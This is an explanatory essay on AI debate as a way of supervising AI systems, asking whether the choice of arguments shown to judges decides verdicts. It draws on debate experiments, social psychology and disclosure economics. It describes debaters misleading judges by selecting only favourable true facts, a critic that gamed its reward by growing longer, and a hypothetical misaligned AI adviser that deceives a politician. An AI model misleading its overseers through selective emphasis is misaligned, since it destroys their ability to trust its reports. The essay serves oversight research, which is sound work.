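# Does the Selection of Arguments Shown to Human Judges Decide the Verdicts of AI Debates?

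## How an AI debate reaches a verdict and where arguments are selected

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the transcript and picks a winner. The transcript contains only a handful of the many arguments the debaters could have made, and a different selection might have led the same judge to the opposite answer. Developers hope to train AI systems on these verdicts, so it matters whether a verdict reflects the question or the arguments that happened to come up.

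### Why debate was proposed

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a person can contribute. On the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. On harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. Debate lets the two systems keep responding to each other until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle.

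### From question to reward

In the simplest version, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks one system as the winner, and the other loses. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al.) gives the example of choosing a holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. Neither has mentioned Bali's beaches or the price of the flight, though both bear on the choice. Such omissions are deliberate, on the theory that strong opponents will steer towards the points that matter.

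Debate formats vary between experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned the debaters opposite answers and gave them three rounds. On some tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, a set-up known as information asymmetry. They quoted passages from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a looser format in which one system proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it. With human judges the texts are shorter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, told each debater to keep to 100 words a turn for three turns. To record their prior beliefs, the judges chose an answer and rated their confidence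 before reading the debate, then chose again afterwards.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge may question it before deciding. Later studies mostly follow the version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The 2024 experiments ran each question through consultancy twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent. Apart from the judge's questions, everything in a consultancy transcript comes from a single interested party, so comparing it with debate shows what the opponent adds.

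A verdict becomes a training signal once it is turned into a number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one player solve a mathematics problem and another criticise the solution. A weaker AI judge then voted eight times, independently, on the same exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward. Collecting that many votes from human judges would be expensive, so the 2018 proposal suggests training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, and its users never see the transcripts that shaped its answers.

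Eight votes on one transcript average out the judge's inconsistency, but they don't account for how the verdict might vary across other transcripts the same two debaters could have produced.

### Where arguments drop out

The first selection happens as the model writes. A language model picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same model given the same instructions can open with a different argument on a second run.

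Some experiments then filter the model's arguments through best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N candidate arguments and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used four candidates and had the debater model choose among them, so three out of every four arguments never reached the judge.

The debater also chooses what to stress. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) staged debates about short detective stories. Both debaters had the whole story and the judges had none of it. Each debater opened with facts that favoured its side, without comment. The debaters were told not to invent anything, but two accurate openings could still leave a judge with quite different pictures of the case.

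Length limits force further omissions. In early runs of the 2026 training experiment, the critic had no word limit, and its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge can keep a critic from making its point properly. A limit on turns also leaves the last statement unanswered. Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion at several stages and distrusting the set-up if each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion at the end.

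Speaking order affects which arguments debaters make, apart from any effect on how the judge weighs them. When debaters speak in sequence, the second can answer the first within the same round, but the first cannot answer the second's closing statement. When they write simultaneously, each sees only the other's arguments from earlier rounds.

Judges also help select the arguments by asking questions. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe informal debates between human experts on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge said little, misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate the judge asked questions throughout, and the finished transcript went to several more judges, who read the answers to the first judge's questions. The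 same group had also spent many hours on debates in which debaters could take back moves in search of "the best transcript", which is roughly best-of-N done by hand.

Recursive debate splits a claim into sub-claims, then splits one of those, and so on until it reaches one that a human can judge directly. This adds another choice, because someone, usually the opponent, picks which sub-claim to dispute, and the judge never examines the others.

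### Chance and interest

These selections differ in who makes them. The debater has a stake in the verdict, and it picks its facts, its best candidate out of four or the sub-claim it will attack. Random sampling and a coin toss for speaking order leave the selection to chance. The experimenter sets word limits and the judge asks questions, and neither gains from a particular verdict, although a skilled debater may learn to exploit the limits and the questions.

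Chance in the selection of arguments makes verdicts vary from one run to the next, but a debater who selects arguments to win can bias verdicts in the same direction every time. If both debaters select equally well, the debate procedure doesn't determine whether their efforts cancel out or the side with the better misleading material gains an advantage.

Training also selects arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues held the earlier turns of a debate fixed, sampled several continuations and rewarded each according to the judge's votes. A line of argument that first appeared by chance becomes more common if it wins. By the end of training, even a random sample from the model comes from a distribution shaped by thousands of verdicts.

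### What it would mean for selection to decide a verdict

Take one question with a known true answer and one fixed way of generating debates. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a judge shown transcript $t$ picks the true answer, and let $p$ be the average of $p_t$ over transcripts. A single verdict is either right or wrong, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. That variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_t) + \mathrm{E}[\,p_t(1-p_t)\,]$$

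The first part comes from differences between transcripts. The second is disagreement among judges who read the same transcript, whether because of their prior beliefs, their attention or plain noise. The transcript share is the first part as a fraction of the whole:

$$\text{transcript share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_t)}{p(1-p)}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and is undefined when every verdict is the same, because there is then no variance to divide.

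Suppose a question has ten transcripts, ten judges read each one, and the true side wins 60 of the 100 verdicts. Those 60 wins could be spread across the transcripts in many ways. For the arithmetic, assume that the share of judges who chose the true side on each transcript is the exact probability that a judge reading it would do so.

| Verdicts for the true side | Accuracy | $\mathrm{Var}(p_t)$ | Transcript share |
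|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 on every transcript | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 10 on five transcripts, 4 of 10 on the other five | 60% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 10 of 10 on six transcripts, 0 of 10 on the other four | 60% | 0.24 | 1 |

The transcript a judge receives has no effect on the verdict in the top row but fully determines it in the bottom row, so there whoever selects the transcript decides the verdict. Accuracy is 60 percent throughout, so a study that reports only accuracy cannot show whether selection decides verdicts.

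A small share of the variance can reflect an effect that most people would call large. In the middle row, a judge who gets one of the better transcripts is twice as likely to be right as a judge who gets one of the worse ones, yet the share is only about a sixth because variance is calculated from squared differences.

The measure also captures only differences among the transcripts that one procedure produces. If best-of-N filtering selected the same misleading argument every time, all the transcripts would be alike and the share would be close to 0, even though selection had lowered $p$. Detecting that effect requires comparing $p$ under different procedures, such as with and without the filter.

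### The experiment that would measure it

To test whether verdicts depend on which arguments judges see, researchers could generate several debates independently on each question, using the same models, instructions and limits. After recording judges' prior beliefs, they would assign judges to debates at random, with no judge reading more than one debate on the same question. They would then compare how much verdicts vary between debates on the same question with how much they vary among judges who read the same debate. A second set of debates, built with best-of-N filtering, would help separate the effect of choosing arguments to win from the effect of chance.

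The main expense is the judges. Ten judges reading a transcript with a true $p_t$ of 0.6 will often split 7 to 3 or 5 to 5, and this noise alone produces an apparent share of about 0.1. With five judges per transcript, it produces about 0.2. The analysis can subtract the expected noise, but the result is less reliable with fewer judges. Twenty questions with ten transcripts each and ten judges per transcript would need 2,000 verdicts. Carro and colleagues had 507 human judges across five experimental conditions.

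A search of recent preprints found no study that has run this experiment. The nearest is the detective-story study by Liu and colleagues, which used 17 dialogues on each of four stories and kept 369 participants for analysis. The researchers planned for 20 judges on each story's baseline dialogue and five on each of the others, which were edited versions of the baseline. To make each edit, they kept the opening turns and the opposing side's text, and rewrote one side's later turns to exploit a bias such as the preference for longer answers. The edits mostly changed how a side argued, not which evidence it chose. The researchers kept an edited dialogue only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the edited side and moved none away, so the set is far from a random sample.

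The edits shifted human verdicts towards the edited side by 8.6 percentage points on average. A swing of that size above or below 60 percent would, by itself, give a transcript share of about 0.03. The full share could be much higher, because an average is a poor measure of how much individual dialogues differ. The share has to be calculated separately for each question, because accuracy in the study ranged from 29 percent on one story to 72 percent on another, and pooling the stories would count that gap as an effect of transcripts.

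The number cannot be calculated from Carro and colleagues' experiment either. They generated one debate for each of 100 questions and added a copy with the order of the arguments swapped, so when debates on two questions lead to different verdicts, the data don't show whether the questions or the arguments caused the difference. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did generate a second debate per question in one test, but they also reversed the order of the answers, used AI judges and reported the effect on average accuracy.

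AI judges would make the experiment cheap, but the result would not carry over to people. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which is not a debate study, had one AI judge assess each of 774 records of AI agents' work eight times. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1 percent of the records. With a judge that consistent, $p_t$ is almost always 0 or 1, so the transcript share is near 1 whenever the verdicts on a question differ. The share would be high mostly because the readers don't disagree with each other, whereas a panel of humans with different prior beliefs would.

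The *Cognitive Science* agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that oversight methods like debate depend on small changes in the input not drastically changing the output, and that it may be impossible to prove that they meet this condition. It therefore calls for experiments with human participants on the effects of small changes, and lists this among the questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Replacing one argument in a transcript with another from the same pool would be one such change.

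## The view that selection decides the verdict

A judge who knows little about a question might move towards an answer each time they read an argument for it. If so, the mix of arguments in the transcript determines the verdict, and anyone who controls the mix can choose the verdict. In the 1970s the social psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained the effects of group discussion in roughly this way.

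### Opinions as samples from a pool

Their theory addressed why discussion can move groups towards an extreme. Researchers gave people "choice dilemmas", in which someone must choose between a safe option and a more rewarding one that might fail. They asked how likely success would have to be before participants would recommend the risk. After discussion, groups tended to settle on a riskier answer than the average of their members' earlier answers. On some dilemmas they became more cautious instead, and later studies found similar shifts in social attitudes and mock-jury verdicts.

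Persuasive arguments theory assumes that each issue has a pool of arguments and that each person knows only some of them. During discussion, people hear arguments from one another and change their views in response to the ones that are new to them. If most of the pool favours risk, most of the arguments new to them will too. Arguments that everyone already knows should not change anyone's view.

*Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) reviews the early tests. When Vinokur and Burnstein (1974) asked people to write down arguments, most of the arguments favoured risk on the dilemmas where groups usually became riskier, and caution on the others. Arguments that all the members of a group knew did not persuade them. Ebbesen and Bowers (1974) counted the arguments in discussions of twelve dilemmas and found a correlation of 0.83 between the balance of risky and cautious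 arguments and the resulting shift.

That correlation could arise because people who already lean towards risk tend to argue for it. But Ebbesen and Bowers also played taped discussions to other participants, varying the proportion of arguments for risk from 10 to 90 percent, and the proportion predicted both how far the listeners shifted and in which direction. Silverthorne (1971) had already reversed the usual shifts. Groups that heard mostly cautious arguments became more cautious on dilemmas that normally made people bolder, and groups that heard mostly risky arguments became bolder on dilemmas that normally made people more cautious. People who heard roughly equal numbers of arguments on each side hardly shifted.

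A more recent experiment comes closer to giving judges different transcripts. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, asked 96 people, in sessions of eight, where to build a leisure centre between two towns. The towns were imaginary, so nobody arrived with arguments of their own. The researchers gave each participant three arguments from a pool of twelve, which had six for each town. A randomly chosen half of the participants got two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half got the opposite.

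For three rounds, participants then exchanged arguments only with people who had started with the same mix. The researchers had arranged the sets so that participants could receive new supporting arguments, but only opposing arguments they already had. Both halves were considering the same two towns, and each person's starting arguments were assigned at random. The experiment showed that exchanging arguments can move people's opinions further apart even when they have no wish to distance themselves from anyone.

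### Arguments or other people's opinions

Social comparison is a different explanation of why groups move. People like to think they hold the admired position at least as strongly as their peers do. When they learn that the others are just as bold, they become bolder to keep up, even without hearing an argument. Hale describes experiments by David Myers and colleagues in which people saw others' answers but no arguments before giving their own. Their answers moved about as far as answers usually do after a discussion. The effect was about half as large in studies where people had already committed to an answer.

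Burnstein, Vinokur and Trope (1973) tried to separate the two explanations by showing people either five or twenty-five arguments, along with the positions of either one or five other people. More arguments produced larger shifts. The number of positions made no overall difference, although people who saw five positions and only a few arguments still shifted. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought both processes were at work. Hale agrees and adds that people rely more on others' answers when the task confuses them.

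The clearest test used groups that began evenly divided. Social comparison implies that each camp should become more extreme, widening the gap, while persuasive arguments theory implies that the gap should narrow because each camp knows arguments the other hasn't heard. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap narrowed dramatically. It narrowed less on popular topics, as expected if people had already heard most of the arguments. This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it also suggests that people can recover from a one-sided sample once somebody presents the other side's arguments.

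Other causes may also contribute. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often members of a group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it, and found that repeating one's own opinion made it more extreme. That would matter less in an AI debate, where the judge mostly reads. Social comparison should also matter little, because the judge doesn't usually know how other judges voted. The arguments are therefore the main remaining influence. Under information asymmetry, nearly all of them are new to the judge, so persuasive arguments theory predicts that selection will have its largest effect on the questions for which people most need debate.

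The main weakness in applying this research to debate is that choice dilemmas have no right answer. The experiments measured movement along a scale, and a judge can move a long way without changing sides.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe a mathematical model called feature debate, in which the question has a right answer and the debaters can do little except select what to reveal. The world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of those features. Both debaters see the whole list. Each announces an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed $N$. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that an opponent could point out a false claim and the judge could check it.

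The judge begins with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly on each revealed feature. After $2N$ features the judge's estimate is

$$\hat f = \mathrm{E}[\,f \mid \text{revealed features}\,]$$

If the debaters answer $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the judge's estimate is $\hat f$, the first debater receives $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$ and the second receives the negative of that, so the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins. The judge's one limitation is that it treats the features as if nobody had picked them strategically.

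In this model, the true answer wins whenever it depends on no more than $N$ features. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does. The judge's estimate will equal the truth, so neither debater can do better than to give the true answer.

One more relevant feature can be enough to reverse this. Suppose a patient has a rare disease only if three markers are all present, and each debater has two turns. All three are present, but the judge starts by giving each marker an independent 10 percent chance. The debater arguing for the disease reveals two of the markers, and the opponent uses both turns to reveal the patient's height and blood type. One marker is still unknown, so the judge gives the disease a 10 percent chance when the truth is 100 percent. In Kovařík and Carey's worst case, the judge ends up at 0 when the truth is 1, the largest error possible.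 Debaters who foresee what the judge will end up believing do best to give that as their answer, so neither may propose the true answer.

A debater can also waste the other side's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where one obscure feature looks like a fatal problem and another obscure feature fixes it. The dishonest debater uses a turn to reveal the problem, and the honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several turns to explain away each problem.

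Real debaters can also summarise, or make a general claim that commits them to something checkable. Kovařík and Carey expect this to make debates more efficient, but a general claim can leave things out.

### Ten true facts

The effect of selection is easiest to see when the facts are independent. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the fact is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose ten such facts bear on a question, six favouring X and four favouring Y, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the answer it favours. A judge who started at even odds and knew all ten would double the odds for X six times and halve them four times, ending at 4 to 1 for X, or 80 percent.

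A transcript has room for only three. If chance picks them and the judge takes them at face value, there are four possible results:

| Facts in the transcript | How often | Judge's odds | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for X | 1 in 6 | 8 to 1 for X | 89% |
| 2 for X, 1 for Y | 1 in 2 | 2 to 1 for X | 67% |
| 1 for X, 2 for Y | 3 in 10 | 2 to 1 for Y | 33% |
| 3 for Y | 1 in 30 | 8 to 1 for Y | 11% |

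One judge in three therefore sees a majority for Y. If every judge picks the answer that looks more probable, the transcript share is 1, because judges who read the same facts always agree. If judges instead pick X at the rate in the last column, the share falls to about 0.19, even though the transcripts are the same.

If an advocate for Y picks the three facts, the result in the bottom row, which chance produces once in thirty draws, happens every time. The judge ends up at 8 to 1 for Y, while someone with all the evidence would be at 4 to 1 for X. Every statement in the transcript is true, so a tool that checked each fact against the source would pass them all. Lengthening the transcript helps surprisingly slowly. An advocate forced to present seven facts would use all four for Y and three for X, which would still leave the judge at 2 to 1 for Y. The odds become even only when the advocate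 has to present eight of the ten facts.

The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) predicts that capable AI systems will often mislead people in this way, by drawing attention to some evidence and ignoring the rest. It imagines a politician whose AI adviser wants to discredit a human colleague. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the adviser gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. The author concedes that the prediction of emphasis without lies is not strongly justified, and the adviser in the story also relies on fabricated reports. Still, the ten facts illustrate why emphasis would appeal to a system that wanted to mislead, since a fact-checker would find no false statements.

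### What the view has to assume

So far the judge has taken the selected facts at face value. Suppose instead that the judge knows there are ten facts, each with a two-thirds chance of pointing to the true answer, and knows that Y's advocate will show three for Y whenever at least three exist. On seeing three facts for Y, the judge then learns only that at least three of the ten favour it. The chance of that is 99.7 percent if Y is true and 70 percent if X is true. The judge's odds should therefore move to only about 1.4 to 1 for Y, a probability of 59 percent instead of 89.

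The judge still leans the wrong way, because knowing that facts are missing doesn't reveal what they are. But a judge who began at 60 percent for X would now stay with X, whereas a judge who took the facts at face value would have to begin at about 90 percent to do so. The same kind of reasoning would help with the rare disease. The opponent had two turns and needed only one absent marker to win, so the fact that the opponent didn't mention one strongly suggests that the third marker is present.

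Knowing that the facts were selected does not fully protect a judge, though. *Selected Facts* (Antić and Chakraborty, 2024) analyses an expert who must reveal true facts but chooses which ones, and an observer who knows exactly how the expert chooses. The expert recommends accepting or rejecting a proposal, and the observer follows the recommendation only if doing so looks worthwhile on average, given the report.

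In their example, a proposal scores 0, 1 or 2 on one aspect and 0 or 1 on another, with all six combinations equally likely. The expert must reveal one of the two scores. The observer wants to accept only proposals that total at least 2, while the expert wants to accept anything above 0. When a proposal scores 1 and 0 or 1 and 1, the expert reveals the first score. An observer who sees that 1 knows the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, so has no reason to refuse it. When a proposal scores 0 and 1 or 2 and 1, the expert reveals only the second score, so the observer can't tell which of the two it is. The expert gets five of the six proposals accepted, including two that the observer would have rejected with full information.

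This works because every disputed proposal shares a fact with an acceptable partner. Antić and Chakraborty prove that, with equal probabilities and equal stakes, the expert can get every decision he wants if and only if every group of disputed proposals shares facts with at least as many acceptable ones. The observer can limit this by deciding in advance which aspects count. An observer who insists on hearing the first score accepts one bad proposal instead of two, because a 0 on that aspect rules out every acceptable proposal. For problems of this form, they find that the observer does best by leaving the expert no choice of facts.

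The observer knows much more about the expert's habits than a human judge is likely to know about an AI debater's, which makes the expert's success more worrying. But the expert has no opponent, and the view that selection decides verdicts also holds only if an opponent can't supply what was left out. In the ten-fact example, an advocate for X could cite six facts, and the divided groups of undergraduates moved closer together once each side heard the other.

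According to the forum post, a second AI might not reliably help, because it would need both a motive and an opportunity to expose the first. A debate gives it a reward for winning and a turn to speak. But the reward has to be zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters can be rewarded when both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's faults. Even with the right incentives, an opponent may run out of chances to speak. In the disease example, the honest debater knows about the third marker and has an incentive to mention it, but has already used both turns.

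## The view that an opponent cancels selection

The original case for AI debate relies on each debater to supply what the other would rather leave out. The verdict should then depend more on the question than on either side's choice of material.

### Why one line of argument might be enough

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for only some judges and questions. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can and looking for whatever the other has missed. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

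The judge reads only a small part of the argument pool, but supporters of this view have an explanation for why that might be enough. All possible debates on a question can be pictured as a tree, with a branch for each thing a debater could say next. The reason one answer is right may depend on the whole tree, which nobody could read, while a transcript follows a single path through it. Similarly, the best opening move in the board game Go depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a beginner can count the score at the end.

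The logic is clearest in a debate with one statement and one reply. Let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after she says $x$ and Bob replies $y$. Alice deserves to win if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

meaning that she can say something that survives every possible reply. The judge has no time to consider every reply, but Bob wants to find one that works. If the best reply he can find fails, the others should fail too. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge capable only of fast calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real debaters don't play perfectly and a human judge is not a reliable $H$.

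On this view, selection makes a short transcript informative, because if neither debater raised a point, neither expected to win with it.

### Debating with pixels

In their one completed experiment, the debaters could only select what the judge saw. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image-recognition network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers had trained it on randomly chosen non-black pixels, and with six random pixels it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2 percent of the time.

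In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels, which they could not alter. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's responses. The researchers ran a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

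| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar need not name a digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Reducing the judge's choice from ten digits to two would not by itself have helped the honest player, because the liar had nine attempts. If the pixels had been the same in all nine games, the honest player would have won only when the judge preferred the true digit to every other digit, as in the ten-way test. The improvement came from choosing pixels to suit the lie. When the liar didn't have to name a digit, any wrong guess by the judge counted as its win, so the honest player had to rule out nine digits at once. Moving second also helped the honest player a little. With six pixels and a named lie, it won 90.4 percent of games when it moved second and 87.4 percent when it moved first.

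In a post about the work, Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. In their example, the liar wants to pass off a 5 as a 6. The liar traces the lower curve, and the honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes are blank. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules didn't let players reveal black pixels. The best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 is a gap where the 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player couldn't show a gap under those rules.

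This judge always gives the same verdict on the same pixels, so the choice of pixels still determined the verdict in every game. With an honest player making half the choices, that verdict was usually correct. The experiment had no condition in which the liar picked all the pixels, so it can't be used to measure how many wrong verdicts the honest player prevented. It does show that a judge can do much better than chance when the two players share the selection.

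It is unclear how far this result applies to human judges. Unlike the network, people may have a stake in the answer, be reluctant to give up an opinion, or struggle to combine six pieces of evidence. The players revealed pixels, which need no explanation, so neither could win through better phrasing. They could also test each move on the judge before making it. Most importantly, the true answer had an advantage because of the shapes of handwritten digits, and the arguments on a disputed question may not favour the truth in the same way.

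Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play either debater or the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, can say anything about it, and may each reveal one genuine pixel. An honest debater, Alice, might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree, so he calls it a blade of grass, and Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the spot. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he concedes that she is right about the colour. Honest players usually won these informal games at OpenAI, though the players generally limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to give the liar time to make up details. These results are encouraging about lies, but a debater who merely omits something has no false account to keep consistent.

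### Silence as bad news

Economists have studied omission in models where an interested party can withhold facts but can't misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples and the law forbids lying. If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with any vague statement, the seller may as well give the exact number.

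Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for a salesman with $N$ pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only $k$ of the $N$ pieces. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the $k$ most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled on average, but the rest of the data stays hidden. A debate with a word limit is more like this case than the box of apples.

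Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally sufficient when the decision-maker is neither. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise their positive result about competition as follows: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A debate between a true answer and a false one seems to meet this condition, because the debater with the true answer gains when the judge learns the truth. The condition fails if both answers are wrong, and the result also requires that the debater be able to prove the truth in the space allowed.

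Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, show that how much a debate discloses can depend on what a reply can do. In their model, an accuser and a respondent compete for public support, and each commits in advance to how its evidence will depend on the truth. The respondent can only add to the information the accuser has revealed in the first version of the model, and can only blur that information in the second. If the contest is zero-sum, full disclosure is an equilibrium of the first version and no disclosure is an equilibrium of the second, whatever the public's prior beliefs.

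Let $v$ be the accuser's expected payoff when the public knows the truth. The accuser can guarantee at least $v$ by revealing everything. The respondent can also reveal everything, which holds the accuser to at most $v$. In a zero-sum contest, neither can then do better than full disclosure. When replies can blur information, each side can instead keep the public uninformed, and the same reasoning leads to no disclosure.

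A debate transcript preserves both sides' words, so in principle a reply can't erase anything. In practice, a confusing reply may leave a judge understanding less than before. The other requirement, that either side be able to reveal everything on its own, is harder to meet because a length limit exists to prevent that.

### Two advocates and ten facts

In the ten-fact example, six facts favour X, four favour Y, and each doubles the odds of the answer it supports. Suppose each answer now has an advocate, who shows favourable facts until they reach the limit or run out. The judge takes the facts at face value.

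| Facts allowed per side | Shown for X | Shown for Y | Judge's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | even |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | even |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 to 1 for X |
| No limit | 6 | 4 | 4 to 1 for X |

When Y's advocate had three facts and no opponent, the judge ended at 8 to 1 for Y. An opponent with three facts brings that back to even odds. This removes the one-sided distortion, but leaves the judge with no sign that X has the better case. It doesn't matter which three facts each advocate picks, so the transcript share is 0, and prior beliefs decide the verdict.

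Random selection would do better than the two advocates in this example. Six facts drawn at random from the ten favour X 55 percent of the time, split evenly 38 percent of the time and favour Y the other 7 percent. A judge with no prior leaning who tosses a coin on ties would pick X about 74 percent of the time, against 50 percent with the two advocates. In the pixel experiment, however, contested selection beat random selection by about 30 percentage points with six pixels. A short debate compares the best few arguments on each side, whereas a random draw samples the whole pool. The ten facts all have the same force, so an advocate gains nothing by choosing carefully among its own, but some pixels were far more informative than others, and the honest player could find them.

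That comparison can also favour the wrong side. Suppose Y has one fact that multiplies its odds by 8, and X has six facts that each double the odds for X. All the evidence together favours X by 8 to 1. If each side may show only one fact, the judge ends at 4 to 1 for Y. With three facts each, the odds are even, and the judge favours X only if the limit is at least four. Both advocates choose their best facts, but X's stronger case consists of many modest points, and a low limit excludes too many of them.

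Irving and colleagues recognise that many judgements require adding up separate lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. They suggest that one debater summarise the evidence and the other be free to challenge any part of the summary. X's advocate could then say that six facts favour X and four favour Y, and the dispute would narrow to whichever part Y's advocate denied. They expect this to work perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Independent facts combine this way, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Irving and colleagues are less sure about evidence that combines in more complicated ways.

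### Knowing how much could have been shown

With five facts allowed per side, Y's advocate stops after four. A judge who knows that there are ten facts has now seen nine, and can infer that the tenth favours X, because Y's advocate would have used the remaining turn to show a fact that favoured Y. That judge reaches odds of 4 to 1 for X, the same as if there were no limit. A judge who doesn't know how many facts exist has no reason to go beyond 2 to 1. An advocate's silence is therefore informative only when the judge knows what the advocate could have said, and Milgrom left open the case in which $N$ is unknown.

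Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a version of that case with one interested party. A drug company publishes the result of a registered trial, and may then run more trials in private and publish only the results it likes. If doctors know that it can run at most three more, it can publish three more results, even from worthless trials, to prove that it has hidden nothing. It can't prove this if they don't know the maximum.

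In Dai and colleagues' main example, the receiver's action gives the sender a payoff of 3 if the chance that the state is good exceeds two-thirds, 0 if it is below one-third, and 2 in between. Suppose a public test leaves the chance at one-half. The sender would then like to run a conclusive second test in private and reveal the result only if it is good. That would raise the payoff to 3 in the good state and, if the receiver suspected nothing, leave it at 2 in the bad one. But a receiver who suspects this will treat silence as a bad sign. Dai and colleagues prove that when the sender's best public test leaves it tempted to do this, there is a range of uncertainty about the number of private tests in which the sender always does worse than if it could promise to hide nothing. An honest debater who has shown everything could similarly do worse because the judge suspects it of hiding something.

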